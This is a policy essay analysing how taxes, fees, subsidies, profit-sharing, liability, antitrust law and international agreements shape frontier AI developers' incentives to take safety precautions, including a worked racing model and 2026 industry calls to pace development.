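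In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Trump has since tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order that December set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it cut off some broadband money to states whose laws the administration considers "onerous". The privacy group EPIC argues that a president can't override state law this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

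Federal pressure may have weakened or stopped state AI legislation even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill much like SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter against it. Both states may have had other reasons.

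A good argument for handling catastrophic risk nationally is that a state that hosts a developer collects the taxes while most of the people in danger live elsewhere, so its legislators have the same kind of incentive problem as the company. Fiefia himself thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and wants states to keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. But he opposes the three-year override in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If Congress overrode the state laws with a weak federal one, developers would have less reason to be careful than they do now.

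## Could taxes, subsidies and profit-sharing bring private and social returns together?

Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority through the budget reconciliation process, although the president could still veto it. A safety law for frontier models would probably need 60 votes in the Senate. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count the lower vote threshold among the advantages of taxing AI.

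A tax also avoids the judgment-proof problem, because the government collects the money before anything goes wrong.

### Charging for harm alone

A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity is expected to do to others. In the worked example, at a risk of 1 in 1,000, the developer would owe $20 billion without the precaution and $10 billion with it. (If victims could also sue for the developer's $1 trillion, the tax should be $19 billion or $9.5 billion, so that the developer doesn't pay twice for the same harm.) The developer would buy the $3 billion precaution to cut its tax by $10 billion. But it would still expect to lose $3 billion by releasing the model, as under strict liability with unlimited assets, so it would withhold a release worth $12 billion to society.

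The table compares this tax with some alternatives at the same risk. The figures are the developer's expected gains in billions of dollars, compared with not releasing the model.

| Policy | Without the precaution | With the precaution | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +9 | +6.5 | Careless release |
| Tax on all expected harm | −10 | −3 | No release |
| The same tax, plus a $15 billion reward for benefits to others | +5 | +12 | Careful release |
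| $5 billion fee on any release | +4 | +1.5 | Careless release |
| $5 billion fee, waived if the developer takes the precaution | +4 | +6.5 | Careful release |
| Half of all gains and losses go to the public | +4.5 | +3.25 | Careless release |

The waivable fee works without a reward because it only has to exceed the $2.5 billion that the developer gains by skipping the precaution. But the government has to know which precaution to ask for, just as it must when it writes a safety rule. At a risk of 1 in 250, the developer would still take the precaution, avoid the fee and go ahead with a release that costs society $18 billion. The full tax with a reward would stop that release, but only if the government could estimate the harm and the benefits.

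### How much do other people gain?

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell and customers kept most of the gains. The developer in the worked example captures 40%, or $10 billion out of $25 billion. If it captured 2.2% instead, others would gain about $445 billion alongside its $10 billion. A careful release would then be worth about $410 billion to society, even at a risk of 1 in 250. If Nordhaus's figure applies to each new model, delay is a greater concern than a catastrophe of this size.

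Early figures for AI also suggest that developers capture a small share of its value. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who put Americans' consumer surplus from generative AI at $97 billion in 2024. Consumer surplus is the most that people would pay for something minus what they do pay. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in about $7 billion in American revenue from generative AI that year, before costs, or 7% of the surplus and revenue combined.

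*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives a later estimate, based on asking representative samples of American adults how much they would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, the later figure gives a surplus of $172 billion a year. But the median answer was only $11.40, so a minority who value chatbots very highly account for most of the total. If every user valued them at the median, the surplus would be about $16 billion. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, although the number of users kept growing.

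Consumer surplus goes to people who chose to use the product, so most of it isn't an externality in the strict sense. It still distorts the release decision, because a developer has little reason to count gains it can't charge for. The surveys leave out what foreigners gain and don't subtract harm to anyone else.

They also measure the value of having chatbots at all, while a release decision is about whether to add one more model. If customers could already use a rival's model that was 95% as good, the $445 billion of benefits to others would shrink to about $22 billion, and the careful release at 1 in 250 would again leave society worse off. Nordhaus's average is therefore too high a reward for most releases. It fits better where no substitute exists, as with a model that found the first treatment for a disease.

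In future, developers may also capture more of the value they create. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) examines what share of customers' spending on AI software and services OpenAI and Anthropic would need in 2036 to justify their valuations. The companies could raise their share by selling completed work instead of access to a model, though probably at a lower profit margin. A developer that kept more of the value would need a smaller reward.

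### What could the government tax?

To tax catastrophic risk, a government needs an estimate of that risk, and Faivre and Cen consider any such estimate speculative. The government could charge the fee Trout proposed for public insurance, which is based on expert surveys, or it could tax something easier to measure.

A tax on tokens, the pieces of text that models process, would cover everyday use but largely miss the training of new models. A tax on rented computing power would also cover training, but developers could avoid it by building their own data centres. An excise tax on data centres' electricity would be harder to avoid, and Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first American tax of this kind. But if a developer moved its training abroad to avoid the tax, people in Virginia would be no safer.

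None of these taxes distinguishes dangerous computing from protective computing. For example, a tax on computing would make OpenAI's new monitoring more expensive. The government could exempt safety work, but developers would then have a reason to label as much of their work "safety" as they could.

Taxing only models above a certain size would encourage developers to stay just below the limit or split a company in two. Taxing every kind of training would also hit small companies that retrain a model for their own customers. A windfall tax on unusually high profits avoids having to define which models or training to tax, but Faivre and Cen acknowledge that it wouldn't price particular harms. A developer that takes precautions would pay the same rate on its profits as one that doesn't.

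They also consider lower taxes for models that pass safety tests. This resembles the waivable fee in the table. It seems the most promising of these designs, as long as the government keeps changing the tests. Otherwise developers could learn to pass them without making their models much safer.

Even a poorly targeted tax could fund oversight. For the 2026 financial year, Congress gave NIST, the US standards agency, at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A 1% tax on what the developer in the worked example earns from one release would raise $100 million. But Congress could spend the money on something else unless the law reserved it for oversight.

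### A price or a limit?

A government could also cap a dangerous activity instead of taxing it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when a regulator doesn't know what caution costs each company. In simplified form, the advantage of a tax over a fixed limit is

σ²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*²,

where σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about the cost of a little more caution, *c* is how steeply that cost rises as a company becomes more careful, and *b* is how steeply the benefit of more caution falls. The tax is better if *c* is larger than *b*, and the limit is better if *b* is larger.

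Suppose the $3 billion precaution cost $12 billion instead. A rule requiring it would waste $2 billion, because the precaution prevents only $10 billion of expected harm. If developers could skip it by paying a $10 billion tax, they would do so, and society would avoid the waste. A tax suits harm like this, which rises steadily with each precaution that developers skip.

Other harm may rise suddenly. If models above some level of ability would let almost any amateur start a pandemic, a tax set slightly too low could fail to stop one. A firm limit on ability would be safer, provided the government knew roughly where that level was.

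In Weitzman's analysis, uncertainty about how dangerous AI is does not by itself give governments a reason to prefer limits to taxes. A regulator that misjudges the harm would set either a tax or a limit at the wrong level, and on average the mistake does equal damage either way, unless the harm is linked to companies' costs.

### Waiting for evidence

The timing of a release matters more when nobody can undo it. Suppose there is a 2-in-3 chance that the worked example's risk is 1 in 1,000 and a 1-in-3 chance that it is 1 in 250. A careful release today would be worth $2 billion to society on average. If a year of research could show which risk was the true one, waiting and then releasing the model only if the risk was 1 in 1,000 would be worth $8 billion on average, minus the cost of the delay. Waiting would be less valuable if the developer could withdraw a dangerous model before it did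 any harm, but nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a whole economy in which society learns about a new technology's dangers over time. In their model, companies should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the harm grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress calls for slower adoption, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The published version's abstract adds a second condition for this result, that the harm must be large.

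They find that regulating every industry alike helps but generally isn't enough. A tax high enough to slow the use of AI in virus research would needlessly hold back translators. According to Quartz, they tentatively conclude that a tax on machine learning might work best alongside restrictions on particular industries.

This model is theoretical, so it can't determine how long to delay a particular release. The case for delay also depends on how people learn about the technology's dangers. Laboratory tests can reveal some dangers before a release, but people may discover others only by using the technology, and they learn less about those by waiting.

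A tax could encourage a developer to wait if the government revised it as evidence came in. With a full tax on harm and a full reward for benefits, the developer would expect the same returns as society, $2 billion from releasing now and $8 billion from waiting. It would then have a reason to pay for the research.

### Paying for what the market neglects

Taxes can't get a developer to release the safer model from the first section, which would benefit society but lose the developer $1 billion. A subsidy of slightly more than $1 billion would be enough, and society would gain $12 billion. If the developer also had to pay for the $2 billion of expected harm, the subsidy would have to exceed $3 billion.

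A government can pay for the work in advance with a grant, or pay for the result with a prize or a promise to buy the product. Grants suit early research, because nobody can yet define success and small teams can't wait years for payment. But with a grant, the researchers get paid even if the project fails.

Purchase commitments leave that risk with the company. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumonia vaccines for poor countries, provided that manufacturers accepted a low long-term price. The scheme probably did more to expand production than to encourage invention, since suitable vaccines were already close to approval. A similar promise might work well for a tool that diagnoses diseases of poor countries, because the buyers could test its accuracy on real patients before they paid.

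Safety is harder to buy this way. A government can offer a prize to anyone who gets a model to reveal how to make a weapon, because experts can check the answer. But it can't easily reward a developer for making a model that won't cause a catastrophe, because years without one prove very little. Basic safety research therefore probably needs grants, especially where rivals could use the published results for free. Some of this research needs less public money, since customers will pay for a model that does what they ask.

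### Does sharing profits change decisions?

AI companies and politicians often propose sharing AI's profits with the public. This can distribute wealth more fairly without making a release any safer. If a developer shares half of its gain or loss from every decision, skipping the precaution is still more profitable, as the last row of the table shows.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. They suggested a threshold such as 1% of world output, which is now roughly $1.2 trillion a year. A company might sign because it would owe nothing unless its profits were larger than any company's in history. But the promise wouldn't affect a release that earns $10 billion unless the company was already near the threshold.

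OpenAI's former profit cap limited its first investors to 100 times their investment. Investors far below the cap would have wanted the same decisions as ordinary shareholders. Those who had reached it would have gained nothing from higher profits but could still have lost their return in a catastrophe. They would have favored precautions, as a lender would, particularly since the nonprofit would have paid for them out of its share. They would also have had no financial reason to release another model. Every extra dollar would have gone to the nonprofit, which would then have had the financial incentive to take risks that these investors had before reaching the cap.

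OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares in 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the company. A charity with that stake in the worked example's developer would gain $650 million if the company skipped the precaution, while other people would bear an extra $9.5 billion of expected harm. The trade would be worthwhile only if each dollar of the charity's grants did about $15 of good. Some philanthropists believe their best grants do better than that, so even sincere trustees might persuade themselves that skipping the precaution was justified.

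The trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate company, shows how a charity's financial interests can conflict with other people's interests. In 2002 its trustees, whose duty was to the school the trust supports, tried to sell the company so that the school wouldn't depend on a single business. Local people feared for their jobs, and the trustees abandoned the sale only after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop it.

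The OpenAI Foundation could reduce its temptation by selling shares and investing the money elsewhere. Its power to appoint directors doesn't depend on its 26% stake, but selling would make it easier for other stockholders to reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove those directors.

### Anthropic's pledges

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the fund might give money to nonprofits or directly to particular groups of people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* says that the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic and that details of its governance will follow. Nothing announced so far gives the fund a say in model releases.

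The fund also has a strong interest in the share price. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying TechCrunch, values the fund's nearly 850 million shares at $95 each, or about $80 billion in total. Anthropic's board may give the fund another 2% of the company if the price reaches about $124.50, 50% above the offer price. Those extra shares would be worth roughly $42 billion. If delaying an important model kept the price just below the threshold, the fund could lose far more than its share of the missed profit.

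Anthropic also matches shares that employees pledge to charity. For longer-serving employees, it adds three shares for each one they pledge, so someone who pledges $1 million directs $4 million to causes they choose. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost those causes $400,000. About half the staff take part. This may matter for safety because employees appear to have a vote on overruling the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the most generous of them now have charitable reasons to keep the share price high.

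TechCrunch expects much of the employees' money to go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations. The money could fund work that markets neglect, but some of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic would then depend on donations of its stock.

Dario Amodei explained the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth as a response to a concentration of wealth that could "break society", according to Fortune (2026). The pledge might also affect the founders' decisions. In Hart and Zingales's model, founders who keep only a fifth of their gains would vote for the precaution if they gave harm to others at least about 5% of the weight they give their own money, compared with 26% for an ordinary shareholder. This assumes that they regard the donated money as gone. If they value what their charities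 will do with it as much as they would value keeping it, the threshold is still 26%.

### Public wealth funds

Several American politicians want the public to own part of the AI industry. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national wealth fund on 1 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Faivre and Cen explain that large AI companies would finance it through a one-time tax paid in stock. They also describe Senator Mark Kelly's plan for technology firms to pay for a fund for workers and infrastructure, and Sam Altman's American Equity Fund, which would distribute gains from owning AI companies.

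A one-time tax doesn't depend on how careful a company is, so it leaves the next release decision unchanged unless the public's shares carry votes. Even with votes, a national fund might choose badly. If a US fund owned 20% of the developer in the worked example, skipping the precaution would earn it $500 million. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if a catastrophe hurt everyone equally, they would bear only about $380 million of the extra expected harm. A government that counted only its own citizens' gains and losses would skip the precaution. The government would also be regulating a company whose profits it shared.

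Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that it give the shares "directly to the public". If all eight billion people owned equal shares in the developer, each would gain about 31 cents from skipping the precaution but bear about $1.19 of extra expected harm. They would vote for the precaution if their shares came with votes and they knew what they were voting on.

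## Can any of this work if rivals are not bound?

So far, the developer in the worked example has had no competitors. Suppose it has one rival, with a similar model that carries the same 1-in-1,000 risk, and each company expects to earn $10 billion. If only one takes the $3 billion precaution, it also loses $4 billion of sales to the other because of the delay.

Society loses little when customers switch, so each precaution is still worth about $7 billion to society. But a developer that takes the precaution alone now gives up $6.5 billion instead of $2.5 billion. In Hart and Zingales's model, shareholders must therefore give harm to others a weight of 68%, rather than 26%, before they vote for the precaution.

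If the two companies could bind each other to take the precaution, the threshold would fall to 13%, because each would give up only $2.5 billion and together they would spare outsiders $19 billion of unpaid harm. Shareholders between 13% and 68% would want that agreement but wouldn't act alone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the industry in July.

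### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a more extreme contest, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

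In an example with two teams, µ and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start at a safety level of 0.9. If one team cuts its level to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The cut also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut are equal and the chance of disaster is 50%.

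With five teams, each would win only a fifth of the time, so the same cut loses each team only 0.002. The teams keep cutting until *s* is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. In general, the chance of disaster among teams that know nothing is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

This table uses the paper's formulas to work out the chance of disaster when µ is 1.

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
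|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams always helps. Extra teams usually make things worse, although they can help when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. More surprisingly, knowing about capabilities adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and one that knows a rival is close behind risks losing its lead by being careful.

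These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that carelessness makes a team much faster. If µ were 2 instead of 1, two hostile teams that knew nothing would take every precaution. The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster and that nobody outside the race can punish carelessness. In the real industry, the second-best developer can still earn billions, and some precautions take little time.

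Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a laboratory game based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. But the game can't show how a company's board would behave with billions of dollars at stake.

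Both hostile teams would gain from an agreement. Each has an expected payoff of 0.25 without one, and would have 0.5 if both chose complete safety. But each would have to know that the other was complying. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. So companies may need information about their rivals once they try to stop racing, even though the same information may be harmful while they race.

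### What gets past each mechanism

| Mechanism | Whom it binds | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policies, charters and trustees | One company | Customers, staff and investors who move to a rival |
| Taxes on data centres or training | Developers that operate in one state or country | Training that moves elsewhere |
| Liability | Developers with assets that a court can reach | Foreign developers with few assets there |
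| Safety rules or compulsory insurance as a condition of sale | Everyone who sells in that market | Sales elsewhere, and models that people download |
| A treaty | Countries that join and comply | Countries that stay out or cheat |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to control, because once they are released a government has no seller to charge or order to stop. Ideas also spread. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese efforts to copy their models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model today.

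Research on pollution havens, countries that attract dirty industry with weak rules, gives some idea of how much activity moves when one country becomes stricter. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) studied American manufacturing between 1977 and 1986 and found that net imports from Canada and Mexico rose most in the industries where pollution-control costs had risen most. Rema Hanna (2010) found that tighter American air-pollution rules led regulated multinationals to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by about 9%.

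Some production therefore moves, but Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018) found that pollution from American factories fell between 1990 and 2008 mainly because factories made the same products more cleanly.

Leakage, where activity moves to countries with looser rules, might be greater for AI than for manufacturing, because a developer can serve customers from a data centre abroad without shipping anything. It also matters more for AI, because moving a dangerous model's training abroad makes nobody safer, whereas a polluting factory's old neighbours at least get cleaner air when it moves.

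Strict rules can also spread, which the law professor Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Companies that can't afford to leave the European market sometimes follow its rules everywhere, because running one version is cheaper than running two. When Europe's data-protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe would not come under the law.

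Whether AI rules spread beyond the places that adopt them will depend on the precaution they require. A developer that tests a model thoroughly for Europe has tested it for users everywhere, but it can switch off a filter in countries that don't require one. The rules will also spread only if the developer values the regulated market enough to stay in it.

### "Someone less careful will do it"

Anthropic used this argument when it dropped its pledge to pause, and the racing model partly supports it. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the level of hostility, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 if hostility is 1, and 0.6 if hostility is 0.5. A careful developer that gives up its lead may therefore hand it to a less careful one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which is critical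 of racing, concedes that those prepared to abandon safety may win the race.

But a lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it to take precautions. It also isn't enough to argue that rivals will carry on anyway. Suppose a developer withholds a model with a 1-in-2,000 risk, and its rival releases one with a 1-in-1,000 risk, as it would have done anyway. The combined risk is a third lower than if both had released their models. Withholding the model increases the combined risk only if it leads the rival to add more than 1 in 2,000 to its own risk, perhaps because the rival attracts the money to train something more dangerous. That could happen, but a developer that relies on this argument should explain why it expects it to. If people who fall behind take more risks, as they did in the experiment, a leader that speeds up may also make its rivals more reckless.

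If five developers each believe that the other four are less careful, at most one of them is right. The argument is strongest as a case for binding every developer at once, and many people in the industry made that case in 2026.

### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Willison quotes it. He counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. The signatories argued that no company or country could slow down alone, but they didn't call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the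 statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first step in his plan was to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to each company's systems and training, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Such access could provide the information an agreement needs. He also asked for an antitrust waiver so competitors could discuss joint limits on their pace. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours.

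They did not all want the same thing. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI had already been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* says the talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not slowing down.

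On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, the accord asks companies to monitor their models' capabilities during training and use, empower an internal team to verify this, submit to an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. The 308-word accord sets no deadlines or penalties. It also does not address the pace of development, so a company could follow all of it and still race its rivals.

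The accord may yet gain some force. In December, the Justice Department cited it in a memo telling companies to have rigorous internal controls (Smalley 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Prosecutors might therefore count weak controls against a company that broke the law, although the department said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI.

### What antitrust officials have said

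American law allows each developer to slow down on its own. An agreement between competitors to slow down is riskier, because section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could see a joint slowdown as a restriction on output. Officials have mostly been willing to discuss cooperation on safety but sceptical of an antitrust exemption.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to the Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A month earlier, he had described near-weekly model releases as evidence of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Someone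 who accepts the racing model might see the same releases as evidence of danger.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He said the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on cybersecurity cooperation to cover AI. He also said any frontier developer that wanted a meeting would get one, though none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

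Under the existing 2014 guidance, competitors can usually share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that this is a useful model for sharing reports of dangerous behaviour, but doesn't settle whether companies may agree on release dates or the pace of development. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect some sharing of information about threats, but presumably not an agreement to slow development.

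A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rivals in court. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a defence for suppressing competition, rejecting an engineers' society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the ruling arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Most of the experts quoted opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

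Guidance wouldn't bind private claimants. Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which made subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers don't object to companies slowing down individually (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They would have to prove that public endorsements of an essay amounted to an agreement. If a government ordered every developer to wait, the companies wouldn't need to agree with one another.

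### Agreements between countries

An American slowdown would not bind Chinese developers. According to Tom's Hardware, Amodei's essay also called for slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily replied that a global safety framework without China is "not quite global". In the racing model, if one side sees a plan as an attempt to defeat it, *e* rises and both sides become less careful.

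The United States and China agreed in 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. Talks could reduce hostility or help one government warn the other about an accident, but they wouldn't oblige either country to slow down. A real limit would require checking how much computing power each side was using and for what, and neither government is likely to welcome inspectors in its most secret data centres.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that countries can deal with leakage. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and later helped poorer members pay for the change. Every country eventually joined. But substitutes soon became available, and no country expected to gain a military advantage by making more of the original chemicals.

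### What holds up under competition

Competition weakens some of the earlier remedies much more than others. In the two-company example, directors who were willing to give up $2.5 billion for the precaution may not be willing to give up $6.5 billion. The $5 billion fee that a developer could avoid by taking the precaution no longer works, even if both companies face it, because paying the fee is now cheaper than taking the precaution when the rival does not. A tax on all expected harm still makes a developer choose the precaution over a careless release, because the precaution saves $10 billion in tax and costs $7 billion, including lost sales.

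A rule barring both companies from releasing their models without the precaution works better still. Neither loses sales to the other, so each gives up only $2.5 billion. Compulsory insurance can have the same effect if the insurer refuses to cover anyone who skips the precaution. In both cases, the government should apply the requirement to everyone who sells in its market, wherever they trained the model. The European Union already does something similar for carbon emissions. It charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for the emissions from making them abroad.

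Profit-sharing might also do more in a race than for a single company. If the winner had to share its gains with the losers, losing would matter less, which means a lower *e* in the racing model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to study promises to share such profits. With two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the risk, but with five teams it reduces the risk only from 80% to 60%.

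None of this reaches a developer that trains abroad, sells nothing in the regulated market and publishes its weights. Governments could try to deny it the chips it needs, as the United States has done to Chinese companies since 2022.
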